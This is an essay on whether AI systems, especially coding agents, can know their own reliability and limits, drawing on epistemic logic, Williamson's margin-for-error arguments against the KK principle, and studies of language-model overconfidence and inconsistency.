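# Can AI systems know their own reliability, capabilities and internal states?

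## What it means for an AI system to know its own limits

An AI system's self-knowledge is its knowledge of which facts it knows, how often it is right, what it can do, and what is happening inside it at a given moment. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked whether someone who knows something must also know that they know it, and logicians have built formal models of that question since the 1950s. Researchers study a more practical question in large language models, the neural networks that learn to continue text and now power chatbots and coding agents: whether a model can predict where it will fail. An agent that cannot do this will take on work it should turn down. But the same ability makes an agent carrying out a cyberattack harder to catch, because it can foresee which actions will fail.

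Suppose a user gives a Python task to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, and asks, before it writes any code, whether it will succeed. The agent answers yes, and its program passes every test. The prediction was right, but that doesn't show that the agent knew it would succeed, because an agent that answers yes to every such request would also have been right here. Even if the agent did know, it may not have known that it knew. That depends on whether it had any grounds for trusting its own answer.

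Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their probability of success on each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they could not. When such a model says it can solve a task, its answer therefore reflects both some information about the task and a general overconfidence, and a single correct answer cannot show which of the two produced it.

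### Four objects of self-knowledge

The agent's yes concerned its success at one task. Self-knowledge can have other objects, and the word "self-knowledge" hides how little they have to do with each other. A system might know:

- that it knows a given fact, for instance that its answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital is knowledge and no mere guess;
- how reliable it is in general, for instance that it solves about half of the tasks of a certain kind;
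- whether it would succeed at a given task, such as the one the user has just described;
- what internal state it is in now, for instance which intermediate result its layers are carrying at this point in a calculation.

A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues illustrates the difference between knowing how often one succeeds and knowing which tasks one can solve. They offered models a series of work contracts, each of which earned a dollar if the model solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Knowing only this rate, even exactly, would not help a model make money, because it would average zero whether it accepted every contract or declined them all. A model that could tell which tasks it could solve would accept only those and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Conversely, a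 model might judge one task correctly because it closely resembles a familiar exercise, yet not know its overall success rate.

Knowing facts also does not mean knowing where one's knowledge ends. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably fail, give the correct answer and explain why it might fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they plainly knew, and none objected that no such question was possible. The researchers point out that a model that can supply the answer should be able to give it when asked. Because the request was close to impossible, the result is weak evidence of how well models can locate their real gaps. But it suggests that a model can have the answer to a question without recognising that this makes the question easy for it.

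What a confidence estimate measures also depends on when the model gives it. A model asked after answering can judge whether its answer is correct, but a model asked beforehand has no answer to inspect. This distinction can be hard to maintain in experiments, because a reasoning model, which works through a problem in hidden text before it replies, can completely solve a short coding task before it states its "advance" estimate. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the budget for hidden reasoning to zero in their experiment with such tasks.

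Knowing internal states differs more from knowing reliability or capabilities than those two differ from each other. A model could forecast its coding success fairly well from published test scores for its model family. A person with the same scores could make the same forecast, because it would not depend on the model's computation at that moment. A model might also correctly report that its present state strongly favours one answer even though that answer is wrong.

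### What "knows" can mean for a machine

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that they could describe what machines know without assuming that the machines are conscious. Engineers who design computer networks routinely reason that a sender "knows" its data packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, and can then discard its copy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) aims to make such statements exact, and notes that no single definition of knowledge is correct for every application. Two meanings of "know" matter most for questions about self-knowledge.

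On one reading, a system knows that p when its internal state rules out every situation in which p is false. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, define knowledge this way for a machine with several components. A global state describes the environment and the local state of each component. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible global state in which that component has its current local state. In the packet example, the sender knows that the packet has arrived because it has arrived in every possible run in which the sender's record contains an acknowledgement. The sender doesn't need to store a sentence saying so. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this approach with the prevailing one in AI, on which a machine knows only the facts that it stores as sentences or can derive from stored sentences.

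Applying the definition requires a complete set of possible situations and a decision about what counts as the system's state. Halpern and Moses list a processor's whole history, its current memory and even the position of its program counter as candidates for the state, and a richer choice yields more knowledge. Even a processor whose state never varies knows, under this definition, every fact that holds in all possible situations. The designer of a network protocol can specify both the situations and the state. For a language model, nobody can write down the set of situations, and it is an open question whether the relevant state is the text the model is processing or the activations, the numbers that its layers compute from that text.

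The main doubt about applying this reading to language models is that knowledge in this sense is a tool for the designer. Fagin and colleagues call it external and say that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of it. Halpern and Moses add that the definition ascribes knowledge to a processor without requiring any awareness and regardless of its computing power. The same gap between having information and being able to use it appears in language models. Researchers can often train a second, smaller program to read a piece of information off a model's activations, but as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it. Evidence of reliance requires an intervention. For example, when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the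 model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A coding agent's activations might differ reliably between tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail, even though it tells the user in both cases that it can do the task. On the ruling-out reading, that agent may well know that it is going to fail, but the user could not learn this from its answer.

The other reading comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended in 1979. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* summarises it as the view that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process. On this reading, a machine knows p if it believes p, p is true, and the process behind the belief generally yields truths. Nobody has to list all possible situations, and researchers can estimate reliability by counting successes. But they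 also have to decide what counts as the machine believing p. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, count a language model as believing p when it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives. They also note that models can complete two wordings of the same fact differently. If a model puts Berlin after "The capital of Germany is" but Hamburg after a longer phrase with the same meaning, it is hard to say what the model believes about Germany.

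Even when the answers are stable, there is a larger doubt about which cases the process behind them is reliable on. Millière and Buckner describe how models can be right for the wrong reasons, because the test items were in their training data or because a superficial pattern correlates with the correct answer. A small change of wording may then lower performance. The coding agent's "yes" might come from a process that is right nine times in ten on familiar exercises and half the time on reworded ones. Whether the agent knew it would succeed then depends on which set of exercises is used to measure its reliability, and a single success doesn't show which set is the right one.

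The choice between the readings also affects the second half of the question about the agent, whether it knew that it knew. If a reliable process produced the agent's "yes" but the agent has no information about that process, it may be unable to establish that the "yes" was knowledge. Finding out whether a process is reliable takes investigation, and looking inward may not reveal it. A reliabilist can avoid this result by holding that an agent knows something only if it also has some knowledge of the process. Goldman came close to this position in 1967 for knowledge by inference, but the condition is demanding and isn't part of the basic theory. On the definition that Fagin and colleagues use, by contrast, a system that knows p always knows that it knows p.

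### Possible situations and the operator K

The formal tools come from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, and above all from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The basic notion is the possible situation, or "possible world", which is one complete way things could be with respect to the matters under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, so there are four possible situations. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two situations without a hen, but she can't tell the actual situation from the one with both animals.

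A situation v is accessible from a situation w when a knower in w cannot rule out v. Using K as the knowledge operator, Kp (read "the system knows that p") is true in w if and only if p is true in every situation accessible from w. Zoe knows that there is a hen, since both of the situations she cannot rule out contain one. She does not know that there is no dog. She also knows that she knows about the hen. She would hear the clucking in both situations, so "Zoe knows that there is a hen" is true in both, and applying the definition again gives KKp, where p is "there is a hen".

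Four general principles about K matter for self-knowledge. In the formulas, the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The last column gives the property that accessibility must have for the principle to hold for every p and q.

| Principle | Formula | Example | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Kp → p | If the agent knows that the tests pass, they pass. | Reflexive: each situation is accessible from itself |
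| Closure under logical consequence | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | If the agent knows that a file is missing, and that the build fails whenever it is missing, then it knows that the build fails. | None |
| Positive introspection, or the KK principle | Kp → KKp | If the agent knows that the tests pass, it knows that it knows this. | Transitive: whatever is accessible from an accessible situation is itself accessible |
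| Negative introspection | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the agent does not know that the server is up, it knows that it does not know this. | Euclidean: any two situations accessible from a third are accessible from each other |

Hardly anyone disputes factivity. Closure holds in every formal model of this type without any added condition, but it implies that whoever knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, which is not true of any person or language model. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a language model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami, and actual models may well have gaps of this kind. A sensible way to keep closure is to read K as covering everything that follows from a system's information, which may be much more than the system can produce on request.

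Negative introspection, the principle that an agent knows when it does not know something, is far more controversial. It fails whenever someone is confidently wrong. An agent that expects to succeed and then fails did not know that it would succeed, because its expectation was false, and it was in no position to know that it lacked this knowledge. The evidence from Barkan and colleagues implies that this happens often. Hintikka also rejected the principle, for different reasons.

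Hintikka accepted positive introspection, however, the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, it starts from a strong concept of knowledge on which one knows p only if one's evidence is conclusive, meaning that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open that one does not know p, further inquiry might reveal that one does not, which would be a reason to stop believing it. Conclusive evidence must therefore exclude that possibility, and whoever has it can know that they know. Hintikka later stressed that the argument covers only this idealised concept, and he doubted that scientists should want it, since conclusive evidence makes further inquiry pointless. The evidence behind a coding agent's forecast about an untried task is nowhere near conclusive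 in this sense, so his argument gives no reason to think that the agent, if it knew, would also know that it knew.

Positive introspection corresponds formally to transitivity. Suppose accessibility is transitive and Kp is true in w. If a situation v is accessible from w, and a situation u is accessible from v, then u is accessible from w by transitivity, so p is true in u. This holds for every u accessible from v, so Kp is true in v. Since that holds for every v accessible from w, KKp is true in w.

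Without transitivity the principle can fail, as an example with three situations, a, b and c, shows. Suppose each is accessible from itself, b is accessible from a, and c is accessible from b, but c is not accessible from a. Suppose also that p is true in a and b and false in c. In a the system knows that p, because p is true in both situations it cannot rule out. In b it does not know that p, because it cannot rule out c. Since the system in a cannot rule out b, it does not know in a that it knows that p.

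This explains why the computer scientists' definition makes self-knowledge so easy. Under that definition, a situation is accessible when the component's local state there is exactly the same. Exact sameness is transitive, so if the state in a matches the state in b, and the state in b matches the state in c, then the states in a and c also match. Halpern and Moses derive both introspection principles from this fact. But exact sameness is a poor model of a knower whose observations are slightly inexact. Such a knower may be unable to tell a from b, or b from c, but still able to tell a from c. Timothy Williamson's case against the KK principle starts from knowers of this kind, whose knowledge needs a margin for error.

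## Reliable knowledge and the margin for error

An observer with inexact information can be right by luck, and a lucky true belief is not knowledge. Bertrand Russell imagined someone who wrongly believes that the Prime Minister is Balfour and infers that the Prime Minister's name starts with a B. The belief about the letter is true, but only because the actual Prime Minister, Bannerman, happens to have the same initial. Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, concludes from such examples that knowledge is a form of reliable belief, but this leaves open what reliability is.

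In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson explains reliability by comparing the actual case with similar ones. A case is a possible situation together with a particular subject and time. Something happens reliably in a case if it happens in every sufficiently similar case. Someone who truly believes p is therefore reliable enough to know p only if they avoid false belief in all sufficiently similar cases. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) notes that Williamson considers belief that is safe in this sense necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. He does not offer this condition as a definition of knowledge, since he thinks every such definition is circular.

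Two more symbols make this condition easier to compare with its rivals. Bp means that the system believes that p, and □p means that p is true in every case similar enough to the present one.

### Safety, sensitivity and robustness

Under the safety condition, a person knows that p only if there is no similar case in which they falsely believe that p: Kp → □(Bp → p). Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the example of a person who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining. A prankster has put a screen outside that shows an image of rain. In a very similar case, the rain has just stopped but the screen still shows rain, so the person's belief is false. The person therefore does not know that it is raining in the original case, although the belief is true.

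Sensitivity, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, requires that a person who knows p would not have believed p if p had been false: Kp → (¬p > ¬Bp). The sign > means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Only the closest cases in which p is false matter, however far away they are. Egré points out that Russell's believer fails this test. If the Prime Minister's name had started with an N, this person would still have thought it was Balfour, and so would still have believed it started with a B.

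Safety and sensitivity often coincide, but neither implies the other. Suppose a coding agent succeeds at every task that would take a skilled programmer 60 minutes or less and fails at every longer one, but predicts success for everything up to 65 minutes. Two tasks count as similar if their lengths, in whole minutes, differ by at most five. When the agent predicts success at a 30-minute task, its belief is safe, because it would succeed at every task between 25 and 35 minutes. The belief is not sensitive, because the closest task it would fail takes 61 minutes, and it would predict success there too. Now suppose a second agent has the same abilities but predicts failure at 61 minutes and success at 62. Its prediction of success at a 58-minute task is sensitive, because it predicts failure at the closest task it would fail, but unsafe, because it wrongly predicts success at the similar 62-minute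 task.

Egré adds a positive counterpart to safety and calls it robustness. A robust knower avoids false beliefs in similar cases and also holds the true ones: Kp → □(p → Bp). Someone who believes that 5 is prime but does not believe that 7 is prime hardly knows that 5 is prime. Failing to recognise 577 as prime does not prevent that knowledge, because 577 is too far from 5 to count as similar. If an agent predicts success at a 30-minute task but has no opinion about a 32-minute one, its belief is safe but not robust.

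This formula alone is too weak, because an agent that predicts success at every task never misses a success and so always satisfies it. Egré therefore considers a second half, Kp → □(¬p → B¬p), which requires the knower to recognise similar cases in which p is false. This half entails safety, as long as the knower never believes both p and ¬p at once.

Some researchers already use a condition of this type for language models. Fierro and colleagues describe work that requires robustness, crediting a model with a fact only if it also answers correctly when the question is paraphrased. However, none of the five definitions of knowledge they formalise is a safety condition.

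### From safety to a margin for error

The margin-for-error principle is stricter than safety. It requires p to be true in every similar case, whatever the system believes there (Kp → □p). Egré illustrates it with baldness. Suppose the boundary between bald and not bald lies at 50,000 hairs, and nobody can see a difference of 1,000 hairs or less. A man with 49,500 hairs is bald, but nobody can know this by looking at him, because a man with 50,500 hairs would look the same and is not bald.

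The principle entails safety, because if p is true in every similar case, no belief that p in any of those cases can be false. But a belief can be safe without meeting the principle. If the coding agent predicts success only at tasks of up to 60 minutes, its belief that it will succeed at a 60-minute task is safe, since it does not falsely believe that it would succeed at a 61-minute task. Under the margin-for-error principle, however, the agent does not know that it will succeed at the 60-minute task, because it would fail at the similar 61-minute one.

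Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, gives an argument for why such a belief is not knowledge. Suppose people judge by eye whether patterns on a screen are dense or sparse. One pattern is dense and the next in the series is not, but people cannot tell them apart by eye. The visual mechanism that classified the first pattern as dense would have classified the second as dense too. Because it could easily have produced a false belief, the true belief about the first pattern was too risky to be knowledge.

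This argument assumes that the belief would carry over from one case to the next, which cannot always be true. If it were, an agent that predicted success at one minute would also predict it at a thousand. Williamson's critics have used this against him. Selim Berker, for example, objects that a person who feels cold at dawn and slowly warms up might stop believing that she is cold at the very moment she stops being cold. Srinivasan replies that the belief doesn't have to outlast the feeling on the actual morning, as long as it does in some sufficiently similar possible case. Whether such a case exists depends on how closely the person's beliefs follow her sensations, which is an empirical question.

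The same reply applies to the agent whose predictions stop at exactly 60 minutes. If it can only estimate lengths roughly, the perfect match is a coincidence, and a slightly different estimate would have led it to predict success at 61. An agent with an exact way of detecting the limit would need no margin, which is why Egré restricts the principle to inexact knowledge. For example, a person can know that 5 is prime although 6 is not, because an exact method distinguishes the two numbers even though they are adjacent.

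### A line of cases with a fixed margin

Williamson's fixed-margin model represents inexact knowledge with four ingredients: a set of cases W, a distance d between any two of them, a positive number r, which is the margin, and a valuation V, which specifies the basic facts in each case. The rule for knowledge is:

Kp is true in w if and only if p is true in every v such that d(w, v) ≤ r.

This is the usual definition of K, with one case accessible from another whenever the distance between them is no more than r. The margin-for-error principle makes p's truth throughout the margin necessary for knowing p, and the model makes it sufficient as well. The model also leaves out belief, so it describes a system that draws every conclusion its inexact information supports, and an actual agent may know less.

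On a line of tasks, with length as the position and a margin of five minutes, accessibility has these properties:

- It is reflexive, because every task is at distance zero from itself.
- It is symmetric, because the distance from 50 to 55 is the same as the distance from 55 to 50.
- It is not transitive. A length of 55 is accessible from 50, and 60 is accessible from 55, but 60 is ten minutes away from 50 and so is not accessible from it.

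Transitivity also fails for things other than numbers on a line. Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* describes an observer looking from some distance at a long row of people standing in order of height. The observer sees no difference between any two neighbours but easily sees that the first person is taller than the last.

### An agent with a sixty-minute limit

In the coding agent example, p is "I will succeed at this task". The agent forms an impression of a task's length from its description. It cannot tell apart lengths that differ by five minutes or less, but it succeeds at every task up to 60 minutes long and fails at every longer one. This cutoff is much sharper than measured success rates show for actual systems.

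When a task takes 52 minutes, the agent cannot rule out any length from 47 to 57 minutes. It would succeed at all of these lengths, so it knows that it will succeed. But if the task took 57 minutes, the agent could not rule out 62 minutes, at which it would fail, so it would not know that it would succeed. Because the agent cannot rule out 57 minutes, it cannot rule out that it lacks this knowledge. So at 52 minutes the agent knows that it will succeed (Kp is true) but does not know that it knows (KKp is false).

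The agent has no reason here to doubt that it will succeed, because it succeeds at every task length it considers possible. However, it has no assurance that its information would still be good enough if the task were slightly longer.

Kp is true up to 55 minutes, because any longer task has some length above 60 within the margin. KKp is true only where Kp is true at every length within five minutes, which means up to 50. Each further knowledge operator lowers the limit by another five minutes for the same reason, so Kⁿp, which is p with n knowledge operators in front of it, is true up to 60 − 5n minutes. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* shows the same shift for "clearly tall", which begins one margin above the height where "tall" begins.

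| Statement | Formula | Task lengths at which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will succeed | p | up to 60 minutes |
| It knows that it will succeed | Kp | up to 55 |
| It knows that it knows this | KKp | up to 50 |
| Six levels of knowledge | K⁶p | up to 30 |
| Seven levels of knowledge | K⁷p | up to 25 |
| It knows that it will fail | K¬p | 66 and above |
| It knows that it does not know that it will succeed | K¬Kp | 61 and above |

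For a 30-minute task, the agent has exactly six levels of knowledge. Six five-minute steps lead from 30 minutes to 60, where it still succeeds, and a seventh leads to 65, where it fails. If the shortest task takes one minute, the agent has at most eleven levels of knowledge about any task.

The number of levels measures how many whole margins lie between the task and the limit. The agent doesn't have to think a sentence with six occurrences of "knows". Dokic suggests that, on Williamson's picture, a strong feeling of certainty should go with several iterations of K, because it indicates a greater distance from the limit. If Dokic is right, an agent that was more confident about a 30-minute task than a 52-minute one would be responding to a real difference in distance from the limit, even though it knows that it will succeed at both.

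Negative introspection fails along with positive introspection, because the agent can lack knowledge without knowing that it lacks it. At 58 minutes the agent will succeed but doesn't know that it will, because it cannot rule out a length of 61 minutes. It also cannot rule out 53 minutes, where it would know that it will succeed, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know. From 61 minutes on, it would lack the knowledge at every length within the margin, so it can know that it doesn't know.

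The five-minute loss at each level depends on the margin being fixed. Williamson calls the simple model a drastic idealisation, partly because its knowers in effect know the size of their own margin, since it is the same everywhere, whereas real observers usually don't know such facts about themselves. *Uncertainty About Evidence* (2019) models a clock seen from a distance and lets the margin vary to some extent independently of the hand's position. In that model, evidence can still rule out a position without establishing that it does so.

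A margin might also grow with the length of the task. If lengths can take any value, not only whole minutes, and the agent cannot rule out lengths up to 10% longer than the actual one, it reaches the n-th level for tasks of up to 60/1.1ⁿ minutes. It therefore reaches seven levels for a 30-minute task and 42 for a one-minute task. Each level still lowers the maximum task length, but by fewer minutes than the level before.

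### What counts as a similar case for a language model

The example treated cases as similar if they were close in length. For a language model, a similar case could equally be another run of the same prompt or a paraphrase of it. No published work seems to apply the fixed-margin model to language models, so the conclusions below are a new application of it. Reynolds (2026) comes close in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asking when evidence about a language model with its prompts and tools supports expectations about nearby tasks. Reynolds calls this patterned support "truth-tracking" but distinguishes it from Nozick's conditions on knowledge.

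Running the same request again can produce a different program, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They turned off random word choice where the model allowed it, but agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Their consistency score for one task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five, or none, give a score of 1, while four out of five give 0.36.

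Suppose that the coding agent predicts success at a 30-minute task and succeeds, but would fail in one run out of five. If we judge by task length alone, the agent had six levels of knowledge. If other runs count as similar cases, it did not know even at the first level, because the same request and prediction could easily have ended in failure.

Applied strictly, this standard would rule out such knowledge. Ordinary random sampling nearly always gives some failing program a probability above zero, so if every possible run counts as similar, the agent can't know that it will succeed. We could require success in only 99% of similar runs, but then closure fails. An agent with an independent 1% chance of failure at each of 200 tasks would know, for each task, that it will succeed, yet it would have about an 87% chance of failing at least one. The operator K cannot represent this weaker notion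 because it requires truth in every accessible case. Leaving very improbable runs out of the similar cases fits the model better, though any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

Even if an agent behaves identically in every run, paraphrasing a task can change whether the agent counts as knowing that it will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. The paraphrases hurt some models' performance substantially more than others', while most models still performed well after changes such as reordered data fields or renamed tool parameters. Suppose the agent solves the 30-minute task as written but fails one paraphrase. If it predicts success for that paraphrase too, its original belief is unsafe. If it correctly predicts failure, the original belief may be safe, but the margin-for-error principle still rules out knowledge. If it predicts failure for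 a paraphrase that it would solve, it has a safe belief that lacks robustness.

An agent working well below its limit on task length may still fail when a task is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues compared three levels of difficulty in the general-assistant tasks and found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness to such changes. They tested only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, so the result may not carry over to programming. Still, it makes it risky to assume that an agent that handles short tasks easily will also cope with unfamiliar wording.

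Even the running example's choice of a slightly harder task is open to dispute. A task in a benchmark is a fixed piece of text, and a 58-minute task could not easily have been a 62-minute one. *Williamson on inexact knowledge* objects to margin-for-error principles on this ground, saying that Williamson's argument for a margin fails when the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. One can answer that the agent might easily have received a different task, which is plausible for an agent that takes whatever arrives in a queue but much less so for one built to do a single job.

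The margin-for-error principle places little constraint on beliefs about settled facts. Canberra is the capital of Australia in every run and under every paraphrase, so □p is true however unreliable the model is. Safety can still fail if it also covers neighbouring beliefs. In one of Williamson's formulations, which Egré quotes, a person who knows p must not hold a false belief in a proposition close to p on a similar basis. If completions express beliefs, a model that completes one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and a reworded one with "Hamburg" violates this condition, so its correct answer is not knowledge.

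The margin for error also depends on how the knowledge is gained. Dokic notes that someone who learns from testimony that a pattern is dense can know this even if the next pattern is sparse, because that margin applies to knowledge by sight. Similarly, a coding agent that has run its program against the tests no longer relies on an estimate of the task's length. The similar cases that matter are now those in which the tests could have misled it. Reynolds makes a related distinction between a model that writes code in one attempt and one that can run the code, see a failed test and revise.

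Srinivasan concedes that it is hard to say which cases are sufficiently similar, and that anyone can dismiss a claim of knowledge or ignorance by judging similarity differently. Williamson responds by letting intuitions about who knows what guide those judgements, which works tolerably well for people looking at rain or trees. Intuitions about language models are much less settled, so it seems better to choose the similar cases according to how someone will use the agent's prediction. A user who will type a request once, in their own words, should count both paraphrases of the request and further runs. An engineer who sends the same fixed prompt every night can leave out paraphrases but should still count further runs.

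## Why knowing one's margin of error conflicts with knowing that one knows

In the fixed-margin model, the KK principle fails because small differences that a knower cannot detect add up to one that it can. A defender of the principle could answer that this is a bad model of knowledge, but Williamson has another argument that does not rely on it. He starts from plausible claims about Mr Magoo, a man with imperfect eyesight, and shows that they contradict the principle.

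### Mr Magoo and the tree

Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a tree that is 666 inches tall, or about 17 metres. He can see that it is neither 60 nor 6,000 inches tall, but he cannot tell its height to the inch. Let pᵢ mean "the tree is i inches tall". As De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, reconstructs it, the argument combines the KK principle and closure with two claims about Magoo:

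- He knows that the tree is not one inch tall.
- He has thought about his eyesight and knows its margin for error, which is that K¬pᵢ → ¬pᵢ₊₁ for every i. If he knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall either. Otherwise he would have told apart two heights that look the same to him.

The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. K¬p₁. Magoo knows that the tree is not one inch tall.
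2. KK¬p₁. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. K(K¬p₁ → ¬p₂). This is one instance of the margin that he knows.
4. K¬p₂. By closure, lines 2 and 3 give him the knowledge that the tree is not two inches tall.

Line 4 has the same form as line 1, but for a height one inch greater, so Magoo can repeat the steps. After another 664 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false.

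At least one premise must be false, and Williamson rejects the KK principle. The fixed-margin model shows that the other premises are consistent. If Magoo's margin is exactly one inch, in the model he knows that the tree is not 664 inches tall but does not know that he knows it. He has 664 levels of knowledge that the tree is not one inch tall, but not a 665th. Each round of the argument loses one level, because two levels of knowledge about one height yield only one level about the next. The KK principle creates the contradiction by restoring the lost level every time.

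Williamson restricts the principle to what he calls pertinent propositions, which here need only include simple statements about the tree's height. Each round of the argument applies the principle once, to one such statement, so it is no objection that people never have thoughts with hundreds of nested "knows".

### A machine that knows its own margin

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent that cannot tell apart task lengths differing by five minutes or less. Suppose it has a 30-minute task and knows from the description that the task is not 300 minutes long. Its developers have measured the margin and described it in the agent's instructions, so the agent knows that if it knows a task is not i minutes long, the task is not i − 5 minutes long either. If it also always knows what it knows and draws every logical consequence, it can rule out 295 minutes, then 290, and so on. After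 54 rounds, it rules out 30 minutes, which is the task's actual length.

An inexact knower whose knowledge is closed under logic therefore cannot both know its own margin of error and always know what it knows. No published work seems to draw this conclusion for AI systems, but the argument does not depend on Magoo being human. The agent also does not need to know how large its margin is. If it knows only that it can never tell apart two lengths that differ by one minute, 270 rounds lead to the same contradiction.

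A developer who accepts the argument has to choose what to give up. Hiding the margin from the agent would be a poor solution, since the agent needs to know how rough its estimates are to allow for errors. Giving up positive introspection does less harm. The developer should then avoid a rule that lets the agent accept a task only if it knows that it knows it can do it, because the agent would turn down tasks of 51 to 55 minutes, which it knows it can do.

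### The cold morning

Williamson's wider argument concerns luminous conditions. A condition is luminous if, whenever it obtains, one is in a position to know that it does. Being in a position to know means that no obstacle prevents knowing, so someone who does what they can to settle the question will know the answer. Feeling cold seems to be an obvious example of a luminous condition.

Srinivasan sets out the argument with the person from Berker's objection, who feels cold at dawn and slowly warms up until she feels hot at noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Four claims about her cannot all be true:

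- She feels cold at dawn.
- She does not feel cold at noon.
- Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold. (Luminosity)
- If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. (Margin)

She feels cold at dawn. Luminosity implies that she knows it, and the margin claim then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Luminosity implies that she knows this too, and so on. Over a six-hour morning, 21.6 million such steps lead to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson keeps the margin claim and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. Similar arguments apply to pain, desire and almost every other condition, except trivial ones such as those that never hold.

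The argument about Magoo concerns a single moment and consists of reasoning he could carry out himself, so it needs closure and his knowledge of the margin. In the argument about the cold morning, the person's powers of discrimination only have to be limited. She doesn't have to know anything about them or infer anything.

Stalnaker (2018) points out in *Diagnosing Sorites arguments* that the KK principle implies that knowledge is luminous, so the cold morning argument threatens that principle too. Suppose the coding agent receives a series of tasks, each a minute longer than the one before. It knows that it will succeed at 30 minutes and doesn't know this at 70, so there is a longest task for which it knows that it will succeed. If knowing that it knows also requires a margin, then at that length it knows without knowing that it knows. A defender of the KK principle who rejects closure,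 or who denies that Magoo can know his margin, still has to answer this argument.

### Why vague words are not to blame

Both arguments resemble the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet if it always did, a single grain would be a heap. The paradox depends on a tolerance premise, which is that if a vague word applies to one thing, it also applies to anything similar enough. Wong, a critic whom Srinivasan answers, argues that the margin claim rests on the tolerance premise that a person who feels cold at one moment still feels cold a millisecond later.

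Srinivasan replies that the support for the margin claim comes from safety. The margin claim is also logically very different from the tolerance premise. The tolerance premise rules out any boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, so it contradicts the fact that the person feels cold at dawn and not at noon. The margin claim requires only that the person stop knowing they feel cold before they stop feeling cold. As Stalnaker notes, it is compatible with a perfectly sharp boundary.

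Srinivasan shows that the argument does not depend on vagueness by giving "feeling cold" an exact boundary. Suppose that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of a certain sensation. At exactly 100 units a person feels cold, but she would be disposed to believe that she did even with very slightly less, when the belief would be false. Her belief is therefore too risky to be knowledge, even though the definition of "cold" is exact. A tree's height in inches is also exact, as is the limit of an agent that succeeds at every task up to 60 minutes long and fails at every longer one. The word "knows" may well be vague, but the fixed-margin model gives it an exact definition and the KK principle still fails.

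### When a feeling guarantees the belief

Critics have mostly attacked the margin claim. Srinivasan's reply to Berker relied on a similar case in which the person's belief outlasts her feeling. Several philosophers deny that such a case is possible. Brian Weatherson, for example, suggests that a single brain state might be both the feeling and the belief about it. If so, a person who has done everything she can to settle the question believes that she feels cold if and only if she does. Her belief is then not false in any possible case, so it is safe even in the last millisecond that she feels cold.

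Srinivasan answers by stating the safety condition in terms of degrees of confidence. In Williamson's sense, a person's confidence in a proposition is how much they rely on it in deciding what to do, which can differ from the odds at which they would bet on it. Someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets might bet at odds that reflect a 99.99% chance of its losing, yet never make plans that assume it will lose. Under the new condition, someone knows p only if p is true in every similar case in which their confidence in p is at most slightly lower.

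Suppose that belief requires 80% confidence. In the last millisecond in which the person feels cold, she is 80% confident that she does. In the next, she no longer feels cold and is 79.99% confident that she does. She has stopped believing it, so her belief still matches her feeling. But she is almost as confident as before, and what she is confident of is now false. Under the new condition, this means that a millisecond earlier, when she did feel cold, she did not know it.

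Berker objects that this condition is too strict. He thinks a person is as reliable as anyone could be if her confidence falls exactly as the feeling fades, and drops below the level needed for belief just as the feeling ends. Srinivasan compares her with Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. His confidence that the glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When it is a fifth full, he is 20% confident, although anyone can see that it is less than half full. So confidence that exactly tracks the water level does not make him perfectly reliable.

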